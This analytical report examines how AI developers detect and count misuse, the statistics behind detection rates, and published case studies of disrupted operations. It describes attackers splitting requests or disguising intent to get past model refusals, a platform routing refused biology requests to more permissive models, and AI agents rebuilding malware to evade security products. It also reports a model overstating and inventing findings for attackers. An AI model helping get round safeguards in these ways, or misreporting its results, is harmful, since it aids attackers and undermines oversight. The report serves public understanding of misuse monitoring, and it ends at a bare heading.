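# AI developers' reports on detected misuse: what they count and what their detection rates can show

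## How AI developers detect misuse and what they publish

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their largest models as online services, so most of what people ask those models passes through the developer's systems. This gives the developer a chance to notice people who want help with fraud, hacking, covert propaganda or weapons, and to end their access. Since February 2024, several developers have published part of what they find. Some publications describe single cases, some give totals of banned accounts, and a few analyse what the banned users were doing.

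A misuse attempt is a request, or a series of requests, for a model's help with a harmful purpose, whether or not the model helps. An intervention is any action a developer takes against suspected misuse, from blocking one response to banning accounts or informing the authorities. Developers call action against a whole operation a "disruption", which usually means banning every account they can link to it. A case goes through many steps before it is published, and misuse can be missed or left out at any of them.

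### From a request to a published case

The first safeguard is the model's own training. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company trains its models to refuse explicitly harmful requests in this field. For dual-use questions, which serve ordinary research but could also serve a weapons project, the models give the general public high-level explanations without the practical steps. A refusal applies to a single request, so the developer needs separate monitoring to learn who made it and what else they have asked.

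Much of the detection layer consists of classifiers, automated models that score requests or responses for signs of prohibited content. OpenAI runs monitors for suspicious biological activity across every product that uses its frontier models. If the monitors flag activity as unsafe, the system blocks the response and starts an automated review, and a human reviewer takes over when needed. OpenAI may then suspend the account or investigate the user further, and in egregious cases it may notify the police. For its Gemini models, Google similarly lists classifiers, protections inside the model and the disabling of malicious accounts.

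Some misuse is hard to recognise in any single message, so developers have to look at how accounts behave. One example is unauthorised distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Each request may look ordinary, and developers are more likely to detect the distillation from the volume of requests or from coordination between accounts that have no obvious reason to act together.

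Developers also get leads from outside. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse of the company's Claude models, divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Anthropic says its leads for the detection step come from its detection tools, its enforcement staff, partners in the intelligence field and open sources (material that anyone can read). Some cases therefore begin because an outsider noticed something, and these cases provide little evidence of how well the automated tools work. Google draws more on outside evidence. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines findings from Gemini with the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that helps organisations after a break-in, so Google's monitoring of Gemini did not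 necessarily catch every case in the series.

Once investigators have a lead, they review the activity to work out what the person was doing and how. They often have to question the evidence, because people who run deceptive operations also deceive their own clients and superiors. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian influence operation whose operators had used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their successes. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI could not corroborate all the claims in those reports, and the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for.

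Attribution means establishing who is behind the activity, and Anthropic attempts it only "where the evidence allows". The conclusions are usually hedged. For instance, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links one espionage operation to Russia based on an operator's language, the group's working methods and its choice of targets. It describes the link as consistent with public reporting on a known hacking group, Midnight Blizzard. In other cases the developer bans the accounts without naming anyone.

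After the ban, Anthropic uses what it has learned to improve its classifiers, policies and product safeguards. It shares findings with governments, other companies and the public "when relevant". Anthropic decides what to publish after it has acted, and it does not pick cases at random. It states that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

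### The path as a funnel

An example with invented numbers shows how much can be lost between the first stage and the last. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month and 1,000 of them involve misuse. The base rate, or prevalence, is the true share of conversations (or users, or accounts) that involve misuse, detected or not. Here it is 0.1%.

The developer can inspect only 800,000 of the 1 million conversations. The others might come from business customers with zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their prompts and responses. Coverage, the share of all relevant use that the developer can inspect, is therefore 80%. If misuse is equally common in the conversations the developer can and cannot inspect, it can inspect 800 of the 1,000 misuse conversations.

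The classifier flags 600 of those 800, so its sensitivity, the share of real misuse it catches, is 75%. It also flags 1% of the 799,200 innocent conversations it scores (its false positive rate), which produces 7,992 false alarms. Reviewers therefore face 8,592 flags, of which 600 are real misuse. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real misuse, is about 7%.

Assume that the reviewers make no mistakes and confirm all 600, the developer acts on 540 of them, and 20 appear in a published report.

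| Stage | Misuse conversations remaining | What determines the loss |
|---|---|---|
| All misuse | 1,000 | |
| Open to inspection | 800 | Coverage |
| Flagged | 600 | Sensitivity of the classifier |
| Confirmed | 600 | Skill and time of the reviewers |
| Acted on | 540 | The developer's rules on when to intervene |
| Published | 20 | The developer's choice of cases |

Precision is low more because misuse is rare than because the classifier is bad. Innocent conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are real cases. If misuse were ten times rarer, the same classifier would catch 60 harmful conversations and raise roughly 8,000 false alarms, and its precision would fall below 1%. This is why developers review flags, either with humans or with a second round of automated review, before they ban anyone. The same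 problem applies to the gravest kinds of misuse, such as help with biological weapons, where real cases are presumably very rare.

The number of detections follows from a short multiplication:

detections = conversations × base rate × coverage × sensitivity

In the example this is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 600. Someone who knows only the 600 cannot calculate the base rate, because a month with 2,000 misuse conversations and a classifier half as sensitive would also produce 600 detections. A rise in detections could also come from a better classifier rather than more misuse. Developers do make such improvements. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that it had used its experience with deployed models to improve its biological safeguards significantly and to fix problems in human review.

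Every number that a developer publishes comes from one of the stages in the table. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This figure belongs to the "acted on" stage and covers only one type of harm. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a figure of "over 40 networks" that OpenAI had both disrupted and reported since February 2024, which belongs to the "published" stage. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) is a Spanish news report on a note that OpenAI published on 20 November 2026. It reports that OpenAI takes action every week against several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts in campaigns to copy its models.

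A count of forty networks in twenty months and a count of thousands of accounts in a week can both be accurate. They use different units and cover different types of misuse, and only the networks had to be judged worth a public report. To give a rate, either count must be divided by the total it was drawn from, such as all accounts active in the same period.

An absence of cases must be interpreted with the same care. Apart from one instance of distillation, none of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Claude Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic points to the safeguards on Mythos, which it says greatly reduce the model's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, and that may well be part of the reason. But having fewer users or failing to detect misuse would also lead to fewer reported cases, because the multiplication above gives a result near zero whenever any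 one of its terms is near zero.

### Three meanings of "detection rate"

People use "detection rate" to mean the share of misuse that the developer catches, the number of detections per million conversations, or the share of flags that reviewers confirm. The last of these equals precision if the reviewers are always right. In the invented example, the three rates are 60%, 600 per million and 7%.

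The classifier catches 75% of the misuse it screens, but it screens only 80% of all misuse, so it catches 60% of the total. A developer could truthfully report either 75% or 60%, but the 75% figure excludes misuse that takes place where the developer cannot look.

The same event can also affect the three quantities differently. The table below compares the original month with two others. In one, misuse doubles and nothing else changes. In the other, the developer makes the classifier more sensitive, so it catches 90% of the misuse in the conversations it checks but also flags 3% of innocent conversations.

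| | Original month | Misuse doubles | More sensitive classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all misuse caught | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Detections per million conversations | 600 | 1,200 | 720 |
| Share of flags confirmed | 7% | 13% | 3% |

When misuse doubles, the share caught stays the same, but the number of undetected misuse conversations rises from 400 to 800. The share of flags that are confirmed falls by more than half when the developer makes the classifier more sensitive, so anyone using that share to measure protection would wrongly conclude that the safeguards had got worse.

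A developer can use its own records to calculate detections per million conversations and the share of flags that were confirmed. It can only estimate the share of misuse it caught, for instance by testing its classifier on labeled examples, because its records don't include the cases it missed. Yet that share is usually what people want to know, and general assurances tend to be about it. In an August report, Anthropic (2025) called its safeguards "generally effective" and described several cases in which criminals had misused Claude. The cases show that the safeguards sometimes failed at first and that investigators later detected the misuse, but they don't show how often either happens.

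OpenAI says it withholds details of its biological safeguards that could help people get around them, and those details could include a precise figure for how much misuse a classifier misses. Publishing the total number of banned accounts carries less of this risk, which may partly explain why totals are easier to find.

### The report series since 2024

Regular reporting began in February 2024, when OpenAI published an account of its action against government-linked hacking groups. Microsoft, its partner in the investigation, published its own account at the same time. A year later, Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that OpenAI was the first AI research lab to issue such reports. OpenAI was already somewhat modest about the scope of its early reports. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) counted more than 20 operations and deceptive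 networks since the start of that year and described the findings as a "snapshot".

OpenAI has continued the series but changed its format. The June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* contained ten cases, ranging from job scams to covert influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, covers two clusters of accounts, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from 8 October 2026, covers two operations, one Russian and one Iranian. CNA noted that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved in the October cases. OpenAI publishes other cases in separate posts, such as one on a distillation campaign that its *Security* news page lists under 30 September 2026. The drop from ten cases to two therefore reflects a change in how OpenAI packages its findings and isn't evidence of a trend in misuse.

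Google's series began with an analysis in January 2025, which Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) updated that November. The group published new editions in February, May, September and November 2026. The newest, dated 16 November, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools, and is closer to a survey of attackers' methods than to a record of enforcement on one service. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, much of it concerns software frameworks that attackers use to automate their work, for example by comparing a program before and after a security update to find the flaw the update was meant to fix.

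Anthropic published its first threat report in March 2025 and others that August and November. Its next report, published in September 2026, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. That report sorts its cases into seven kinds of harm: hacking, fraud, surveillance, covert influence, distillation, work on conventional weapons and the misuse of biology.

The three series overlap, so adding their cases together could count the same campaign more than once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people who misuse AI seldom use only one platform and sometimes use several companies' models at different points in the same operation. Two developers may each report their own part of one campaign, or one may report it while the other never notices. A company that publishes no such series may have less misuse on its services, monitor them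 less closely, or share what it finds only with governments and other firms.

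## What counts as an intervention

Developers can act against suspected misuse in many ways, and most of these actions never appear in a published total. The table lists the main actions, from mildest to most serious.

| Action | Usual trigger | What it stops | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | A request that looks harmful on its face | One answer | Case reports only |
| A classifier blocks the response | A score above the developer's threshold | One answer that the model would otherwise have given | Case reports only |
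| The service ends the chat, warns the user or suspends the account for a short time | A flagged request or conversation | That conversation, or all use of the account for a while | None so far |
| The developer bans the account | A confirmed breach of its rules | Use of that account | Totals for some kinds of misuse |
| The developer removes a network | An investigation that links several accounts | Use of every account the investigators found | OpenAI's count of networks, and case reports |
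| The developer tells other companies | Signs that the same people use other services | Nothing until the other company acts | Case reports only |
| The developer tells the authorities | A threat of serious harm, or child sexual abuse material | Nothing until the authorities act | OpenAI's counts of police referrals and child-safety reports |

### Refusals, warnings and tips

After a refusal, a person can still rephrase the request or take it elsewhere. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who developed malware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user broke the work into smaller pieces. Counting refusals would give a high success rate in this case, even though the user still got help with a working set of spying tools.

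Even when a user can't get around a model's refusal, the refusal may change little outside the chat. In OpenAI's February 2026 report, Nimmo and colleagues describe a user who tried to use ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, which the model refused to do. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that Chinese law enforcement had then launched the campaign without OpenAI's model.

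In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced several steps that fall between a refusal and a ban. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), which summarises a company post of 30 October, ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, and OpenAI plans to let it end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence. Developpez's *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* (2026) reports that OpenAI may temporarily suspend an account if ChatGPT ends several of the user's chats for this reason. A more cautious answer is also an intervention, but the user may never notice it and no published figure includes it.

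OpenAI has a similar system of escalating penalties for people who ask for child sexual abuse material. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that it starts with a warning and a 24-hour pause. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account and a report to the police. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, however, says that OpenAI has not set 24 hours as the standard length. It adds that the measures cover personal accounts but not business, education or healthcare workspaces, so the same request can lead to a suspension in one product but not another.

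These milder steps could reduce the number of accounts a company bans, because some people will stop after a warning. The number of bans could therefore fall even if just as many people tried to misuse the service.

Tips between companies have the opposite effect, because two companies can each count an intervention against the same operator. OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who had returned to OpenAI's platform after earlier enforcement. Anthropic investigated and removed an account that was producing political tweets in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans.

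### What "disrupted" means

Anthropic's September 2026 report, in its chapter on conventional weapons, defines "disrupted" as "we banned every account we could link to the actor" and says this shut down the whole operation. But investigators can only ban the accounts they find, and outsiders can't tell how many they missed. The operation may also continue without the developer's model. The chapter describes a group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons. Before Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built simulation software that ran offline and did not need Claude.

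The definition also covers accounts that did nothing harmful. In another of these cases, a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used Claude to write software for a swarm of armed drones. The team designed the drones to select targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team and found that eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work.

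Under Anthropic's definition, disrupting this team means banning all nine accounts. That makes sense as enforcement, since the team could otherwise have moved the weapons work to one of the other eight. The number of bans is harder to interpret as a measure of misuse, because the nine accounts belonged to one operation and only one had weapons work on it. Recording nine bans for weapons development would count the bans correctly but overstate the number of accounts used for weapons by a factor of nine.

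OpenAI's count of over 40 networks has a different problem. It covers only published cases, but others repeat it without saying so. Dataconomy's *This is the kind of request that gets you banned by OpenAI* (2025) says only that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks, which makes it sound like a count of everything the company had acted against.

### Requests, accounts and people

The choice of unit matters most in Anthropic's figures on distillation. Anthropic attributes each campaign in the table to a Chinese AI company. An exchange is one request and Claude's response to it. The last column is a simple division.

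| Company | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 56 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | about 270 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 273 | 770,609 | about 2,800 |

Moonshot's campaign involved the most accounts of the three but the fewest exchanges. It would add about 20 times as many accounts as Zhipu's to a total of banned accounts, although Zhipu extracted more than twice as many exchanges in the same number of days. In a count of operations, each campaign would count once. Zhipu's exchange figure includes only the exchanges that passed through one step of the company's process. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over the same ten days.

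A single account can also serve more than one operation. Anthropic attributes the largest distillation campaign it has reported, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to Alibaba. Some of the accounts in that campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic listed the accounts behind each campaign, adding up the lists would count these shared accounts more than once.

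The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people involved. One account in Anthropic's report belonged to a reseller who served more than a dozen unrelated customers. The Iranian malware developer, who worked alone or in a small group, used 16 separate organisations on Claude, each with a single operator account. Some attackers use access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so the account in the AI developer's records belongs to a victim. Anthropic describes a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties that used only stolen keys.

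### One grant application, followed to the end

A single entry in a report can represent a complex case. In one from May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. It causes fever and severe pain, sometimes for months, and has no licensed treatment. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism's genes to give it new or stronger properties. They wanted to study changes in how well the virus spreads and escapes the immune system. Work of this kind could help people develop vaccines, but it could also produce a more dangerous virus.

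The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, so the safeguards had worked on each request, but Anthropic still investigated. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute, and Anthropic found this combination worrying.

The investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to language models. Many were virologists linked to civilian and military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service with zero data retention. Its developers also used Claude through separate accounts to build the platform. They had set up a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them.

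By the end of the investigation that month, Anthropic had banned all the accounts it associated with the platform. It also worked with partners to take down the networks that had relayed the traffic, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with government authorities.

The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the researchers were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The developer changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had presented the task as a way to reduce needless refusals. Claude also gave editorial help with the results of the chikungunya research. Anthropic infers from this that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. Anthropic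 says it is still banning accounts connected with the platform as it detects them.

Anthropic published all this as one case study. A count by request would include every blocked exchange, and a count by account would include the bans in May and each ban since, but Anthropic gives neither number. A count of people would differ again, because the platform served dozens of researchers. The companies that Anthropic warned may also have acted themselves.

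A high number of bans can also reflect one operator's persistence in returning. Suppose an operator opens ten new accounts every month and the developer finds and bans all of them. After a year, the developer has issued 120 bans, all to one operator who never lost access for long. A developer that was slower to notice the new accounts would report fewer bans while doing a worse job.

### The ground of a ban and the danger suspected

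A ban shows that the developer believed a user had broken a rule, but that rule may have little to do with what worried the investigators. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom peptides and a system for designing new ones. In another, a researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme. Anthropic discusses both cases under biological misuse, but it banned the accounts for using Claude from regions where it does not offer the service.

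Anthropic's biological classifier had let most of this work through, as the company intended. The classifier is meant to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these researchers were studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. A researcher doing the same work from a country Anthropic serves would not have broken the regional rule, and the classifier probably would not have stopped them either.

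These two cases could be classed as biological, based on the suspected danger, or as access from a prohibited location, based on the reason for the ban. The same ambiguity affects other kinds of harm. In a fraud case, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps with AI personas that posed as real people. Most of its accounts belonged to proxy networks, and Anthropic says its general measures against abusive accounts often catch accounts of this kind. Anthropic also asks some users to verify their identity, for instance when their accounts show signs of resale, and bans those who fail to do so. A record of such a ban would not necessarily show what the user wanted from the model.

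In other cases, the rule that users break addresses the harm the developer is worried about. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI banned users who had asked ChatGPT to design tools for monitoring social media, because the requests broke its policy on national security.

With dual-use science, it is often unclear whether anyone attempted misuse, because an attempt requires a harmful purpose and the developer cannot observe purpose directly. Anthropic describes the people in its five biological cases as working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withholds their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them at risk.

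A researcher asking Claude for help might answer honestly and still not know the work's real purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the programme's goal. Anthropic also argues that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, since capable ones would hide it.

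Investigators therefore rely on indirect signs, such as the topic, the institution and any attempt at concealment. Hiding one's location is fairly weak evidence, because anyone in an unsupported region has to do it to use Claude, whether they work on vaccines or weapons. The toxin researcher also told Claude to keep the descriptions of some agents vague in progress reports. This is more suspicious, though ordinary secrecy around state-funded research might explain it. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether to count the same account as a misuse attempt.

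### When developers tell the police

Developers refer far fewer people to the police than they ban. On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users around the world had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons. Its sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate". According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high school biology student could follow.

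OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report the users to the authorities, and no law required it to report them. The interventions in this episode were therefore hundreds of bans and no referrals. Some of the answers were given before the bans, so a ban total that included these users would not show whether they had already received help. The period is also uncertain, because Pearl places the requests in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder writes of requests since that summer.

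OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons, and that it sends such cases to law enforcement when it judges them credible, real-world dangers. This implies that none of these users met that standard. That judgement may have been right, since people also ask about poisons out of curiosity or to test a chatbot. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) notes that the intent behind similar requests at other AI companies remains unclear. But OpenAI made its judgement in private, so outsiders cannot check it.

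The company's threshold had already drawn criticism after a mass shooting. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and injured about 25 before taking her own life, according to the Canadian police. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

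OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who found no "credible and imminent planning". This matches the rule that Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* had described earlier, under which a reviewer could report someone who posed an imminent threat to others.

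OpenAI has since loosened the rule. A case can now qualify even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. In her letter of 26 February, O’Leary writes that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She also writes that OpenAI began this revision with outside experts "several months ago", which was before the shooting. After the shooting, OpenAI promised to strengthen the criteria again, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

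OpenAI made the promise about returning users because it had failed to catch one in this case. It already had a system for spotting people who open new accounts after a ban, but it discovered the attacker's second ChatGPT account only after her name became public. It then gave that account to the police. The German broadcaster DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the community for not alerting law enforcement. British Columbia sued the company in September 2026.

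OpenAI says that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for this number, and Bot Mutiny notes that it gave no breakdown. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of policy on strategic risks, was asked about referrals at the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024. *Southport Inquiry*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that the 200 referrals concerned credible and imminent attack planning, and that experts in OpenAI's legal team make the decisions. OpenAI has therefore kept the words "credible and imminent" after the revision, but it now asks for less explicit evidence that a threat is both.

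It is unclear whether any of the 200 cases involved poisons or biological weapons. O'Leary's letter discusses violent activities in general, and OpenAI's promise that it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account does not show how it would treat the users in the Wall Street Journal's report. Referral counts would also be difficult to compare over time, because they can rise without any rise in threats. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account in 2025 but did not refer it, and says it would do both today. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

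OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports about child abuse that the company sent in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects them. The page also lists 794 government requests for user data over the same period, including 28 emergency requests. These do not count as interventions by OpenAI because the authorities initiated them.

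Less is known about Anthropic's threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that the company reported two users to the police within six weeks and had published no threshold for either referral. Brinsa is a consultant writing on his own site, so this is weak evidence for how Anthropic decides. Two would also undercount the times Anthropic has told the authorities about misuse, since it shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with governments.

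## Case reports of disrupted operations

Most of what developers publish about misuse consists of case studies. A typical case study describes who the users appeared to be, what they asked the model to do, how far they got and how the developer responded. Readers learn much more from this than from a count of bans, but they see only the cases the developer chose to publish.

### How developers choose cases

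Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its September 2026 report, so some kinds of misuse could be very common without appearing in it. One example might be asking Claude to correct the spelling in a scam email.

The number of pages given to each type of harm doesn't show how common it is either. Anthropic devotes 40 pages of the report to influence operations, 37 to hacking and only four to fraud. The fraud chapter contains a single case, the network of dating apps, whose AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

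Developers also need enough evidence to describe a case. Anthropic chose the 832 accounts in its study of cyber misuse because it had enough detail about what their users had done. Case reports therefore tend to cover people who do much of their work through the model, since someone who asks only two questions leaves investigators little to describe.

Publishing only the most striking cases can make detected misuse look far more advanced than it is. Suppose a developer uncovers 200 operations in a year, 190 crude and 10 advanced, and publishes 12 of them, including all 10 advanced ones. Advanced operations then make up 83% of the published cases but only 5% of those uncovered. If the developer uncovers 380 crude operations and 10 advanced ones the following year, its next report could look the same, even though it uncovered twice as many crude operations.

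### Two espionage campaigns

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes what is probably the best-known case. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002, short for "generative threat group", its label for people it has caught abusing AI.

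The operators kept the campaign hidden for a time by misleading Claude about the purpose of the work, but their sustained activity triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying targeted organisations. It confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

The case attracted attention mainly because of how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work on its own, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. It bases this estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

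The percentage depends on what counts as tactical work. The operators first built the software that gave Claude its tasks and connected it to hacking tools. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people did this part and that it was the hardest. Counting that work would raise the human share, though nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much. Klein also estimated that the same campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

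According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The September 2026 report describes GTG-20006, a Russian operation that Anthropic tentatively connects to Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, in the group's planning, reconnaissance or live attacks. Some were only potential targets, but the group stole email from at least eight organisations. It also copied mailboxes at two or more makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

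This group used AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because attackers can now get past a new detection faster than defenders can develop the next one. It qualifies this with "at least in theory", and it doesn't report how quickly the agents rebuilt the malware or how often they succeeded.

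Anthropic doesn't explain what first drew its attention to GTG-20006 either. The case therefore shows what the group did with Claude, but not which of Anthropic's detection methods worked or how long the group had been active before it was detected.

### Weapons and biology

Anthropic found a guided-weapons group in Yemen through its own investigations into suspected weapons development. The group had three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. The users ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing guidance software and another reviewing it.

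Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The users concealed what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. They also test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours they returned to Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon, but it says it could see only a limited part of the programme.

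The case report gives no figure for how many requests the safeguards blocked, only "many", which could mean half or 99%. Even a high percentage wouldn't show how much the safeguards achieved, because a few answers may have been worth more to the group than all the others. The case also can't show how far the group would have got without Claude, since they already had expertise and hardware.

In biology, the same safeguards had very different effects in two cases. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher in a region it doesn't serve had spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on highly pathogenic avian influenza, or bird flu. The virus has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but it does not yet spread efficiently between people. To study how it adapts to mammals, the researcher planned to engineer viruses with traits linked to that adaptation. Such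 research could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also create a new dangerous strain.

The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all with Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says this is because its classifiers block such work on stronger models. It judges that Claude's help was mainly clerical, such as data analysis and study design. Anthropic inferred that the group had physical samples of the virus, based on labels in the data the researcher shared with Claude.

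Anthropic presents the case as evidence that its safeguards are robust enough to force researchers onto weaker models. That may be true of this researcher, but the case cannot show whether others have done similar work on stronger models without Anthropic noticing.

The case involving orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox, gives some reason for doubt. A customer of the reseller that had more than a dozen clients used Opus 5, a much more capable model, to write a complete grant application in about an hour. The model drafted the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The application described live viruses and high-containment facilities at a state-linked infectious disease laboratory.

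The applicants proposed to identify viral genes that disable part of the immune response, and to confirm that deleting one of them weakens the virus in mice. Anthropic says its classifiers allowed the request because the work was dual-use and focused on weakening the virus. It adds that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's defences. A strong model refused one kind of virus research but wrote the proposal for another, so the influenza case alone would give too favourable an impression of the safeguards.

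Anthropic withholds the specific agents and research techniques in its biological cases, as well as the names and countries. This is sensible, because the details could help someone cause harm, but it also prevents independent virologists from checking whether the work was as dangerous as Anthropic suggests.

### A scam network reported by WhatsApp

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, published on 31 July 2026, describes a network that very probably operated from Cambodia. The network used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams, and to impersonate the police. The scammers created fake profiles, translated their messages to targets and made images of forged documents. OpenAI began investigating after receiving a lead from WhatsApp.

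Besides the scams, OpenAI saw some users keeping records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations that referred to detention and escape attempts. These are signs of forced labour, which journalists and others have documented in scam compounds in the region. OpenAI says it cannot determine the circumstances of any individual, so some of the accounts it banned may have belonged to victims of trafficking.

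The harm to the people the network targeted is much less clear. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' own messages that they may have contacted hundreds of people. The scammers also mentioned individual victims who lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses and does not know the total. ChatGPT was only one of the network's tools, and the payments took place elsewhere.

Case reports on influence operations can have similar gaps. Anthropic often sees propaganda while users are still writing it, but cannot follow the operation once it goes live. It then relies on public sources and other companies to find out whether anyone read the material. Its investigation of a Russian operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner, which also helped confirm who was involved.

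### What a case can prove

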